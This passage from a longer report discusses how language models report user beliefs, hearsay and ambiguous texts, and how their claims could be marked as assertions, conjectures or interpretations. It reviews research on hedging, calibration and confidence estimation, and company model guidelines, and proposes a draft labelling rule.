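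The simplest case is repeating back what a user has just said. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight (downloadable) models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing the attitude, from "I am certain" to "I seriously doubt". The right answer is always yes, because the question is about the user, not X.

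When a user stated a false belief, the models often denied that the user held it. With "I believe", they were 28 percentage points more accurate when the statement was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt" it reversed to −14 points, so the models were more willing to accept that a user doubted something when the doubt was justified. They were asked about the user's attitude to the statement (its force) but answered according to whether the statement itself (its content) was true.

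The models' written reasoning supports this. In a sample of it, 43% of responses tried to check whether the statement was true. On false statements, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. That is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For the four plainest belief verbs, accuracy on false statements was 48% with the ordinary prompt, rose to 81% when they forbade fact-checking, and fell to 37% when they required it. The models evidently can separate the user's belief from the facts, but often don't. The format may be partly responsible, since it offered only yes, no and "undeterminable". In conversation a model can say "Yes, you believe that, but it's wrong", which both reports the belief faithfully and corrects it. Training that rewards only the correction may produce a model that misreports what its users believe.

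Hearsay is a subtler case because the speaker passes on a claim without vouching for it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and a hypothesis about it, and asked how likely the hypothesis was before and after one new piece of information. The information came as either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang ran 15 set-ups, including recent models such as gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5. In 13 of them, the hearsay wording reduced the average shift in probability by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points.

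For gpt-6.1-sol, a plain fact moved the estimate by 25.3 points in the expected direction, and hearsay moved it by about 20. Jhang had no human figures for comparison, so it is unclear whether discounting hearsay by about a fifth is right. A small discount may be reasonable, since someone who says there is a festival down the road is usually correct. Hearsay also moved the same model's estimates in the wrong direction more often, in 11.7% of cases compared with 9.2% for plain facts. This is more surprising, because a reader who only trusted the information less would move a shorter distance in the same direction.

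Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested a wider range of wordings on facts the models already knew. They wrote 65,778 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 styles, and counted how often a model gave up its own correct answer. Across the 16 models they analysed, "might be" and "My brother believes" were less persuasive than average, as they should be. Appeals to authority were more persuasive, which is reasonable if the authority is real. But commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and talking to the model as if it were a small child were also more persuasive than average, though neither gives any evidence for the claim.

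Responses to suppositions are harder to judge. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and the model then says that London is the capital, it may be answering within the supposition, as the user asked. It would be a mistake only if the model carried the supposition over into a later answer, which Du and colleagues didn't test.

In some languages a speaker can hardly avoid marking where a claim comes from. Turkish, for example, has two past-tense verb endings that do this, called evidentials. The ending *-DI* traditionally goes with what the speaker saw or vouches for, and *-mIş* with hearsay or inference. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences that began with a source, such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." or "According to the lady next door, the water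 ..." Both sources are second-hand and differ only in how far one would trust them. Among the answers that used either ending, people chose *-DI* 68% of the time after trustworthy sources and 52% after doubtful ones.

Ten models, most of them small or adapted for Turkish, did this much less reliably. When the models filled the gap freely, Gemma 3 27B shifted in the same direction as people, from 98.5% to 88.9%, while Orbita shifted in the opposite direction. Some models produced almost no usable answers. When the models had to choose between the two endings, most shifted slightly in the same direction as people, but no single model's shift remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

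Karakaş and Şimşek describe the models' accuracy on that forced choice as near chance, at 50% to 58% for nearly all of them. They counted *-DI* as correct after a trustworthy source and *-mIş* as correct after a doubtful one, but the Turkish speakers' own answers score only 58% by that measure. The best model, a Turkish version of Gemma 2, also scored 58%, and its shift of 16 points matches the human one. The comparison is rough because the people filled gaps freely and on fewer sentences. But when native speakers follow a pattern only loosely, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned it, and the size of the shift is a better one.

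### One reading given as the only one

A report is wrong if it changes what the writer committed to, whereas an interpretation can be sensible and still be wrong. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally argue over the meaning. They include vague words, like "tall", and words with several distinct meanings, like "harmful". They exclude cases where the context makes one sense clearly right, so a model needn't explain which kind of bank it means when someone asks about a mortgage.

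In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue because it had to remove books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is an obvious borderline case, but a yes or no answer wouldn't tell a librarian that, which is what they would most need to know. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may get one name, with no hint that the model had to choose between, say, productivity and leadership.

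Gur-Arieh and colleagues list nine harms at three levels:

- **Process:** people stop weighing the readings themselves, lose practice at doing so, and hand the power to settle meanings to whoever built the model.
- **Output:** the user sees fewer readings, and the model's own value judgements pass for neutral description.
- **Ecosystem:** an early reading hardens into the default, different models converge on it, groups that relied on a loose shared term fall out or talk past each other, and everyone gets worse at tolerating ambiguity.

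Marking a sentence as an interpretation most directly addresses the harms to output, because it shows the user that the model chose between readings. It won't do much about ten million people getting the same reading first. The list of harms also consists of arguments and examples rather than measurements, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick one meaning to be useful at all.

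Purushothama and colleagues put each of their 138 insurance disputes to 15 models, wording the question in nine ways while keeping the facts and the policy the same. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", another reversed this to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was (or wasn't) covered. The verdict was consistent across the wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, and GPT-4 accounted for five of those. Three of the models gave the same answer to every dispute when the question was a simple yes or no.

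Some of the question forms are awkward even for people, such as asking whether they disagree that someone is not covered. But leaving out the four forms that caused the most trouble raised full consistency only to 33%. GPT-4 also came closest to the human verdicts. With the plain yes-or-no question and a threshold fitted to the human data, its probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Purushothama and colleagues think that being wrong in one case in six rules out such a tool for judges. Martínez, whose study they discuss, found a similar match on real court cases but was more optimistic, because courts don't match ordinary readers very well either.

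These results complicate one of the more practical ideas in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' paper, a content-moderation system that gives a model each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to a person. This would be an easy way to find out which sentences need an interpretation mark, but with models as unstable as these, almost every case would look borderline.

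A firm answer doesn't show that a clause is clear, either. Few people thought the paint was covered in Belinda's case, but GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her. Purushothama and colleagues report that a follow-up by Petersen and others found that GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers across wordings but still didn't match human judgements well. Greater stability is welcome, but when answers stop changing with the wording, users lose the one outward sign that a clause might be open to dispute.

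The study's format also rules out the best answer. The lay people could say "can't decide", but the models had to say yes or no. Where people were evenly split, the reply "It depends what you mean by 'accessory'" would have counted as a failure to follow instructions.

### The claims that a benchmark left out

Disputed readings also tend to disappear from the data that developers use to check their models. Cresta, which sells call-centre software, has a product that reads customer conversations and answers questions such as "Why did the customer choose the plan?" To test whether the answers were faithful, Shin, Dalal and colleagues (*FECT*, 2025) asked annotators to label each claim as factual or not, given the conversation.

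At first the annotators barely agreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shin and colleagues then wrote a guideline that made annotators break each claim into parts, distinguish the concrete words from the subjective ones, and check the links between the parts separately. Agreement rose to 0.58. Much of the early disagreement therefore came from people using "factual" in different ways, and a trainer who treated every first-round disagreement as a sign of ambiguity would count too many claims as ambiguous.

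Some disagreements remained after discussion. One customer wrote that she was concerned because her insurance card hadn't arrived, and the claim was that she was frustrated. Another said he was happy with the coverage of his new plan, and the claim was that he chose the plan for its coverage, though he also seemed to be moving house. Shin and colleagues decided that people could reasonably judge such claims either way, so they removed 84 claims (31 about feelings and 53 about causes or other relations). Agreement on the remaining 410 was 0.82.

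Omitting the disputed claims is defensible for a benchmark with only two labels, and Shin and colleagues are open about it. They give the counts and say that they want to work on the disputed claims next. But the omission leaves out about one claim in six, and readers could easily forget that the headline figure describes agreement on claims selected because people agreed on them. The best automatic judge reached an F1 score of 0.86 at spotting unfaithful claims (F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims it catches with the share of its flags that are correct). That score would be the same whether the judge accepted or flagged all 84 disputed claims.

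Cresta's customers can't leave those claims out, because anyone who asks why people choose a plan is asking for a cause, and causes were the largest group of omissions. Under the working test for interpretation, the annotators had in effect already sorted the data. The claims they could agree were faithful are reports, even when they involve a small inference, such as taking "That's great news!" as satisfaction. The 84 omitted claims are interpretations, or in some cases conjectures about what the customer was thinking. With a third label, they would have been the most useful examples in the set for teaching a model when to mark a claim as an interpretation.

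### Working through one clause

The trampoline dispute shows what a marked answer could look like. In an example based on a real case, a contractor has insurance for claims that arise from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline for a family, who successfully sue him after their daughter injures herself on it. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge who dealt with the real case, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that when he asked about the trampoline, ChatGPT answered without qualification that installing one can be part of landscaping. Other prompts produced the opposite answer.

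Suppose that John asks a model whether he is covered, and that the policy doesn't define the word. The model should first report the clause, in the policy's own words, so that John can check it. Then it should look for readings that a competent person might actually hold. "Landscaping" could mean reshaping the ground for use or looks, or it could mean tending and arranging plants, soil and other natural features. (It could also mean painting landscapes, but nobody would read an insurance policy that way, so there's no need to mention it.)

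The model next needs grounds for preferring one reading. A trampoline that sits flush with the lawn requires someone to dig a pit and reshape the yard around it, which favours the broader sense. Against that, the girl was hurt on a piece of play equipment and not by the earthworks. The answer might run:

> Your policy covers claims arising from "landscaping" but doesn't define the word. I read it as including this job, because sinking a trampoline into the ground means excavating and reshaping the yard. The main alternative is that landscaping covers only planting and grounds care, in which case the trampoline is play equipment and you aren't covered. The insurer is likely to argue this, so it's worth checking whether your original application describes your work.

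The first sentence is a report, and "I read it as" marks the interpretation. "Because" introduces the grounds, and the answer also includes the rival reading and what it would mean for John. "You're probably covered" would have given him a rough idea of the odds, but he wouldn't know which word the dispute depends on or what to look for in his papers. The marked version takes five sentences, which is reasonable for a question about a lawsuit but would be tiresome for one about a film review.

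The same steps give a different result for the chair's letter. The model can report the phrase "a year of transition", but nothing in the letter favours a dividend cut over the other readings, so the model has no grounds for saying "I read this as a warning". Unless it finds evidence for a cut, such as a fall in the company's cash or similar wording before an earlier cut, it should give the user the phrase and the possible readings without choosing between them.

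## Choosing the words or labels that carry the mark

The answer about the trampoline marked an interpretation with "I read it as", and earlier examples marked a conjecture with "I suspect". A trainer could list such phrases, reward the model for using them and count them to see whether the training worked. But a listed word won't always hedge, because whether a word like "probably" weakens a claim depends partly on what the user asked.

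### How a hedge works

Van Elswyk explains this with his positional theory. A speaker who utters a declarative sentence signals who takes what position towards its content. By default, the speaker signals that they know it, which is the idea behind the knowledge norm. A hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one, for example that the speaker only thinks so. Van Elswyk treats a bare sentence like "The monstera wilted" as having an unspoken "I know" attached, which "I think" replaces. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to most flat assertions but an odd one to "The monstera wilted, I think", since the speaker hasn't claimed to know.

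The replacement happens only when the words under the hedge answer the question by themselves. If somebody asks "Which plant wilted?" and hears "The monstera might have wilted", the answer is that the monstera wilted, and "might" weakens it. But if the question is "Might the monstera have wilted?", the reply "Yes, the monstera might have wilted" isn't hedged, because the question was about a possibility and the speaker has confirmed it. A speaker who was unsure whether it was possible would say "I think it might have."

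Van Elswyk tests for a hedge by putting "I don't know. But" in front of the reply. "I don't know. But probably the monstera wilted" is a sensible answer to "Which plant wilted?" If the question was "Which plant probably wilted?", the speaker seems to deny knowing the answer and then give it. He finds the same pattern with verbs, auxiliaries and adjectives.

The user with the company report might ask "Why did sales fall?" and read "The July price rise probably caused the drop", which is a weakened answer about the cause. If she had asked "Is the price rise the probable cause?", the same sentence would be a flat assertion about the odds, and the model would need good grounds for those odds. A program that counts hedge words would give both answers the same score. Benton and van Elswyk show that the two uses invite different objections, which can help a human grader tell them apart. Someone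 who disagrees with the first answer would say that a lost contract caused the drop, while someone who disagrees with the second would say that the price rise is an improbable cause.

"I think" is a clearer hedge at the end of a sentence, where van Elswyk finds it very hard to hear as anything else. At the start, it may simply answer a question about what the speaker thinks, which people often ask chatbots. "Must" is a bad choice for marking a conjecture, although people often use it when they infer something. Linguists disagree about whether "The price rise must have caused the drop" is any weaker than "The price rise caused the drop", and van Elswyk thinks it isn't. Two hedges can also work as one. In reply to "Which plant wilted?", "I think the monstera might have" comes across as one hedged answer, so a trainer shouldn't reward it as two.

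The theory assumes that unhedged sentences signal knowledge, which Mandelkern and Dorst dispute. Even if they are right, the warning about word lists still applies, because "might" would hedge some answers and be part of the claim itself in others.

### Changing the claim, the commitment or the source

In *On Hedging in Physician-Physician Discourse*, Ellen Prince, Joel Frader and Charles Bosk (1982) distinguished two kinds of hedge in doctors' conversations with each other. "Approximators", such as "sort of" and "about", change the content of a claim. "Shields" change the speaker's commitment to the claim but not its content. Some shields, such as "I think", express the speaker's doubt, and others, such as "according to her doctor", attribute the claim to somebody else.

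A model can easily use an approximator where it needs a shield. For example, it might write "The price rise partly caused the drop" when it doubts that the price rise had any effect. The sentence asserts that there was an effect, so a grader who counted "partly" as a hedge would be rewarding an unmarked conjecture. The reverse mistake is to treat "Sales fell about 12%" as doubtful because it rounds an exact figure of 11.8%, when it is an ordinary assertion.

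Ken Hyland's *Hedging in Scientific Research Articles* (1998) shows why published science is an awkward source of hedges for a language model. Scientists hedge to state a result precisely or to show how certain it is, but they also hedge to keep themselves in the background ("these data suggest") and to leave readers room to disagree ("we believe"). One phrase often serves several of these purposes. A model that learned its hedges from such articles may write "suggests" because it is conventional in them, whatever the evidence. "I suspect that the price rise caused the drop" is clearer than "The data suggest that the price rise caused the drop", which leaves it unclear who is conjecturing.

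Speakers can weaken a claim by attributing it to someone else, without expressing any doubt themselves. Van Elswyk's example is answering "Which plant wilted?" with "Theresa said that the monstera wilted." Listeners usually take the speaker to be no surer than Theresa, but the speaker can cancel that impression by adding "And she is right." "Theresa knows that the monstera wilted" doesn't hedge, because it presupposes that the plant wilted.

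When a model cites a company report, its wording can signal whether it vouches for a claim. "The company says that sales fell 12%" might make the user wonder whether the model doubts the figure. If the model is willing to vouch for the figure, it is better to state it directly and add a page reference. Reporting verbs can also make a claim too strong. "The chair says that the price rise caused the drop" attributes the claim only to the chair, but changing "says" to "reveals" commits the model to it as well.

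Evidentials, like the Turkish verb endings in Karakaş and Şimşek's test, mark the source of a claim directly. English speakers can add an optional word such as "reportedly" or "apparently". An evidential doesn't have to weaken a claim, since it can also mark something the speaker saw happen. Benton and van Elswyk count an expression as an evidential *hedge* only when it points to a source that people typically regard as unreliable. A speaker who uses a grammatical ending for hearsay can even then deny the claim without contradicting herself.

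### Every sentence, or only the exceptions

If an unmarked statement already signals knowledge, the model needs to mark only conjectures and interpretations. This is how people normally write, and it keeps answers short. The drawback is that when the model omits a needed mark, the sentence looks exactly like a justified assertion.

Marking every sentence would expose the omissions, but it would also make the text exhausting to read. Benton and van Elswyk note that "Jane left the party, I know" sounds redundant. A sensible compromise is to mark only the exceptions in the text and keep a separate record with a label for every claim. The user gets a readable answer, and the trainer can check the record for claims that should have been marked in the text.

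The marks could be numbers instead of words, but a number gives only part of what the user needs. "70%" gives the odds that the price rise caused the drop but leaves out the evidence. For some interpretations, a number barely makes sense. If "landscaping" has two acceptable meanings, it is hard to say what would be 60% likely. How people respond to words and numbers is a separate question that requires experiments with readers.

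### How three professions do it

Mathematicians call a claim a "theorem" if it has a proof and a "conjecture" if it doesn't. In *Theoretical Mathematics*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn (1993) worried that speculative work, much of it inspired by physics, was blurring this distinction. When somebody announces a result without a full proof, others have little reason to supply one, because the person who announced it already has the credit. Jaffe and Quinn proposed that speculative papers use "conjecture" in place of "theorem", "predict" in place of "show", and "supporting argument" in place of "proof". Ideally, the title or abstract would also contain a word like "speculative".

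Several mathematicians, including Michael Atiyah, objected the following year, partly because they thought so much policing would stifle new ideas. But Jaffe and Quinn were right that a label does little if the rest of the text contradicts it. If a model writes "(conjecture)" after the price-rise sentence and then advises the user to reverse the increase, she will probably follow the advice. Labelling is also easier in mathematics than for claims about sales, because mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a proof.

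ICD 203, a directive for American intelligence analysts, requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. It also ties words for likelihood to ranges, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, which reflects how well supported it is, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood. This rule is useful because readers easily confuse the two. For example, one can be highly confident that a coin has only an even chance of landing heads.

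Likelihood words also leave out how a possible cause compares with the alternatives. If the price rise has a 40% chance of being the main cause and every other candidate has a 10% chance, the price rise is "unlikely" under ICD 203, even though it is the first thing the user should look into.

Radiology reports usually describe what the images show under "findings" and give the radiologist's view of what it means under "impression". A shadow in the lung belongs in the first section and "probable pneumonia" in the second. These headings save the radiologist from marking each sentence, and they work well for doctors who have learned the convention, but most chatbot users haven't learned one. Headings are also lost when someone copies a sentence into an email, whereas "I suspect" stays in the sentence unless the person deletes it.

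None of these conventions separates conjecture from interpretation. An analyst's "judgement" might be a guess about a hidden missile or an interpretation of an ambiguous phrase in an intercepted call. That matters less among specialists, who can usually tell which is meant and can ask each other. The user with the company report needs the difference stated, because she would check a conjecture about sales by looking for more data and an interpretation of the chair's letter by rereading it.

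### Labels for machine claims

Two proposals from 2026 attach a status to each claim that an AI system makes. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, deals with scientific claims. Li gives each claim four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary (such as the patients or conditions it covers) and a modal status, such as "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". Evidence *licenses* a claim if the support it provides covers what a claim of that kind requires. If the system's first draft of the claim is C and the evidence is E, calibrating the claim means finding

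Cal(C, E) = the strongest claims in {claims no stronger than C} ∩ {claims that E licenses}

"Claims" is plural in the definition because there may be more than one. "The price rise may have caused the whole drop" weakens the status of the original sentence, and "The price rise caused some of the drop" reduces its scope. Neither is stronger overall, so if the evidence supports both, the writer has to choose.

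Li also offers a seven-level ladder of wording. At the lowest level, a system is said to have "proposed a possible mechanism". The next levels are for mechanisms supported by a simulation, then by an experiment, then by independent data. The highest levels cover causes, general regularities and practical uses. Li applies the ladder to Google's Co-Scientist, a system that suggested existing drugs for treating a form of leukaemia. Some of the drugs worked against leukaemia cell lines in the laboratory. This result justifies a claim about activity in those cells, but not the claim that the system discovered a treatment.

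Li's most useful suggestion for a chatbot is to pair each claim with the stronger one that the evidence doesn't support. For example, a chatbot could say, "Sales fell soon after the price rise, but the report doesn't show that the price rise caused it," which prevents the most likely misreading in one sentence. Like Jaffe and Quinn, Li recognises that a title or a figure can imply more than any sentence in the text. The weakness of Li's approach is that it depends almost entirely on how much evidence a claim requires, which Li leaves to each field. The paper is conceptual, and Li doesn't test whether any system can assign the levels correctly.

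Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, get closer to something a programmer could build. They specify a record that accompanies an AI system's answer and links its claims to evidence. In one version of the specification, a program turns scores in the record into a label. It goes through these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

| Order | Label | Rule |
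|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
| 2 | Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| 3 | Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| 4 | Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and attributed mass at least 0.65 |
| 5 | Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
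| 6 | Uncertain | None of the above |

Declared confidence is the confidence the system reports, and grounded confidence is a separate score built from components that the record preserves. An auditor can see exactly why a claim got its label, which is an advantage over asking a model to pick an adjective. If a score is missing, the program skips the conditions that need it instead of treating the score as zero. This avoids presenting a missing score as a measured one, but it also means that, oddly, a claim without an evidence score can't be labelled "speculative" and could still be labelled "probable" if its grounded confidence is high enough.

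There is also no label for an interpretation. "Contested" comes closest, but it depends on a low coherence score, and John's insurance policy could be coherent and still leave the word "landscaping" open to two readings.

Ozturk and Aydiner, who work for the organisation that develops the system they evaluate, report the failure of a measure that scores how well a source supports a claim by comparing their words. They tested whether it could separate claims the source contradicts from claims the source doesn't address. Its AUC was 0.008, against the minimum of 0.65 they had set. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1, so the measure ranked the examples almost perfectly backwards. This is probably because "Sales did not fall 12%" contains most of the words in "Sales fell 12%", while a passage about office furniture contains none of them. The measure doesn't feed into the labels,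 but its failure is a reason to be wary of basing labels on shared words.

Their contradiction detector caught 52 of 59 contradicted items in a constructed test set. On answers from live use, the main version caught 33 of 59 invented answers and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 clean ones, which did not meet their criteria. In another experiment, the passage containing the answer was lost before it reached the model in 118 of 221 selected cases. A repair fixed all of them, but until then a record could have linked an answer to evidence the model never received.

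Ozturk and Aydiner propose a test of whether the system assigns its labels consistently but report no results from it. So far, neither proposal includes evidence that a machine can label claims correctly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith apply honesty norms only to sincere assertions, not to performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's own views. For example, Claude isn't lying when it argues for something it doubts in a persuasive essay that a user asked for.

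A conjecture fits neither category well. A model that writes "I suspect the price rise" is giving its own view, so it isn't performing, but it also isn't asserting that the price rise was the cause. The constitution handles such cases through calibration, which means Claude should base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Askell and Carlsmith also treat deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty, so hedging everything would not meet the standard.

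Calibration doesn't obviously cover a confident interpretation, like the tutoring chatbot's reading of *The Great Gatsby*, because a model can express its confidence accurately without mentioning rival readings. The honesty section also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis and calls for balanced perspectives where relevant. Those parts might help, but the section has no separate instruction to label interpretations as interpretations.

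OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the *Model Spec* as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version tells the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should be more explicit when its confidence is lower or when a mistake would do more harm. By that test, the price-rise sentence needs a mark because the user may change her prices.

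The model should use ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. OpenAI suggests "I don't know" when the model has no leading guess, "I think" or "It might be" when its leading guess could well be wrong, and "If my sources are correct" when the source of the doubt matters. "I don't know" makes no claim, but the other phrases are shields in Prince and colleagues' sense, and "If my sources are correct" also works much like an evidential.

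OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking discourages needless hedging, but a conjecture's rank depends entirely on whether it turns out to be right. If the model says, on good evidence, that it suspects the price rise, and the cause turns out to be a lost contract, its answer ranks below no answer. On Simion's account the model did nothing wrong, and the user may well have been better off with the lead.

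Another part of the *Model Spec* comes closer to covering interpretation. When a request is ambiguous, the model can make an assumption and say so. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, a good answer lists those in Rochester, New York, and adds that the user may have meant another Rochester. An interpretation needs almost exactly this form, a reading followed by an alternative, but OpenAI applies it to the user's own words and not to documents the user wants explained. In a passage about not flattering users, the *Model Spec* also says that the model can "articulate its interpretation" and its assumptions when a question is subjective.

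OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the *Model Spec*. The most recent, from August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes include nothing about marking interpretations. OpenAI has most of the guidance needed, but neither its October 2025 text on uncertainty nor Anthropic's honesty section distinguishes guessing at a fact from choosing a reading of a text.

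### A draft rule

A trainer could start from an instruction like this:

> State a claim flatly only if you could answer "How do you know?" with a source or a check, and give the source if there is one. If your evidence favours a claim without settling it, write "I suspect", name the evidence and say what it leaves open. If you have no evidence, say you are guessing, or offer the idea as something to check. If competent readers could interpret a text differently, quote it, write "I read this as", and give your reason and the main alternative. If nothing favours one reading, give the readings without choosing. When you pass on a claim you don't vouch for, say whose it is and keep their hedges. Mark each claim once, in the same sentence. Give percentages only if asked.

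The exact phrases matter less than using each one for a single purpose. "I think" is missing because people use it for conjectures, interpretations and matters of taste, so it wouldn't show the user which of these she was reading. Under this rule, the answer about sales becomes:

> Sales fell 12% in the third quarter (results table, page 4). The report doesn't give a cause. I suspect the July price rise, because the drop came soon after it, but the timing doesn't rule out something else, such as a lost contract. You could check whether sales fell most for the products whose prices went up. The chair also refers to "a year of transition". This could hint at a dividend cut or mean a change of management, and I found nothing else in the report that favours either reading.

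The first sentence has no hedge because the page reference is enough support. The model should say "I suspect" only if it gives the price rise a probability above 50%. Otherwise, it should describe the evidence without saying that it suspects the price rise.

The new answer is more than twice as long as the original, and some users will ask for one line. The model can then leave out the page number, the suggested check and the chair's letter, but it should still write "I suspect the July price rise" rather than "The July price rise".

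## Working out which act each sentence has earned

To teach a model the draft rule, a trainer needs a few thousand example sentences, each labelled with the correct act. Labelling them all by hand is slow. Labelling by the model's confidence alone would be quick, but it would mislabel a confident reading of an ambiguous letter. The procedure below uses confidence as one of several checks. The trainer splits the answer into claims, finds out what each one rests on, estimates the model's confidence in it, looks for rival readings, and then assigns the act. Researchers have studied the confidence step heavily, but the full sequence is a proposal, and a trainer should test it on a few hundred hand-labelled sentences before relying on it.

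### Splitting the answer and finding the grounds

"Sales fell 12% because of the July price rise" contains an assertion and a conjecture, so no single label fits it. Splitting every sentence into its smallest claims solves this, but Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, score whole sentences because they take less processing, are easy to interpret and are closer to how people write. A trainer could split a sentence only where its parts rest on different grounds. Any condition, hedge or attribution has to stay with its claim. If the splitter turns "The chair says that demand may recover" into "Demand will recover", every later step will judge a claim that the model never made.

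Each claim then needs a note of what it rests on:

- a supplied source, if the trainer can find the passage;
- a calculation, if she can rerun it;
- an inference, if something in the model's context is evidence for the claim without stating it;
- recall, if nothing in the context bears on it.

The model can propose the answer, but the trainer should check that the passage exists and supports the claim.

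There is a linguistic reason to keep this note separate from any confidence score. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, adopt a scheme from the linguist Kasper Boye that divides the meaning of words like "must" and "apparently" into evidence (where the claim comes from) and commitment (how strongly the speaker backs it). A witness and someone repeating gossip can be equally sure of a claim but have different evidence for it.

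### Estimating the model's confidence

Intrinsic confidence is how firmly the model holds a claim. The usual way to estimate it is to ask the same question again many times and see how often the new answers contradict the sentence. If K is the number of new answers, the estimate is:

confidence = 1 − (number of answers that contradict the sentence) / K

With 20 new answers and 3 contradictions, the result is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85.

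*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses 20 samples because earlier work found little benefit in taking more. A second model compares each sample with the sentence. Its judgments matched human labels on 98% of 300 test examples. Those examples came from short question-answering tasks, so the comparison may be harder for a page of business analysis.

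Even with a perfect judge, 20 samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model agrees with itself. If it contradicts itself in 3 of the 20, the measured rate of agreement is 0.85, but the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 0.64 to 0.95 (a 95% interval). That is too imprecise to treat scores of 0.85 and 0.90 as different.

Samples that don't mention the claim are another problem. Liu and Cohan count each of them as half a contradiction. *IUQ* (2026) and *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) count only the samples that entail the claim, so a sample that omits it lowers the score as much as one that contradicts it. Suppose that 13 samples agree with a claim, 3 contradict it and 4 don't mention it. The claim's confidence is 0.85 if the trainer counts only the contradictions against it, 0.75 if she also counts each omission as half a contradiction,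 and 0.65 if she counts each omission as a full one.

How to count samples that omit a claim matters most in long answers, where one sample may discuss the chair's letter and the next may not. An omission often reflects a choice of what to include rather than doubt about the claim. Counting it as half agreement seems a reasonable default, but if most samples omit the claim, the trainer should ask a narrower question, such as what the chair meant by "a year of transition", and sample answers to that.

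Claims in a long answer also depend on each other. If a model makes up a lost contract in its second sentence, its third may build on it. *IUQ* accounts for this by adjusting each claim's score for the number of unfaithful claims before it, whose influence fades exponentially.

For long answers, the model in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reasons about the question, lists its claims, and writes a confidence between 0 and 1 next to each. To create the first training examples, Liu and Wang checked the claims against retrieved evidence and had another model revise the confidences. Supported claims got more than 0.8, those with inconclusive evidence about 0.5, and unsupported ones near 0.

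After full training, these confidences separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of about 0.67 on each of three benchmarks, where guessing would score 0.5. The untrained model scored 0.54 on one benchmark but 0.69 on another, a set of biographies, where training didn't improve the ranking. A trainer can therefore get a confidence for every claim, but can't yet use it alone to decide what the model may assert. Liu and Wang also trained the model's confidences to predict whether a claim is correct, whereas sampling estimates how firmly the model holds it.

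### Errors that the model repeats

Agreement between samples measures how often a model produces an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in 8 samples out of 10, which gives it an agreement score of 0.8.

Language models often repeat the same wrong answer when asked a financial question several times. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 questions that required a calculation from excerpts of company filings. When all eight resampled answers agreed with the original, the original was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. These models were small and ran without a reasoning mode, and a current frontier model would make fewer mistakes.

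But reasoning doesn't necessarily make the remaining mistakes easier to spot. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the wrong answers two Qwen3 models gave on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. The share of problems that the model mostly got wrong also fell by a factor of 2.7. The trainer therefore gets fewer errors, but a larger share of them look like firm knowledge because the model repeats the same wrong answer.

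Rewording the question catches some errors that resampling misses. However, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that change with the prompt from those that persist under any rewording. The persistent errors probably come from misconceptions or partial knowledge in the training data.

### What other signals add

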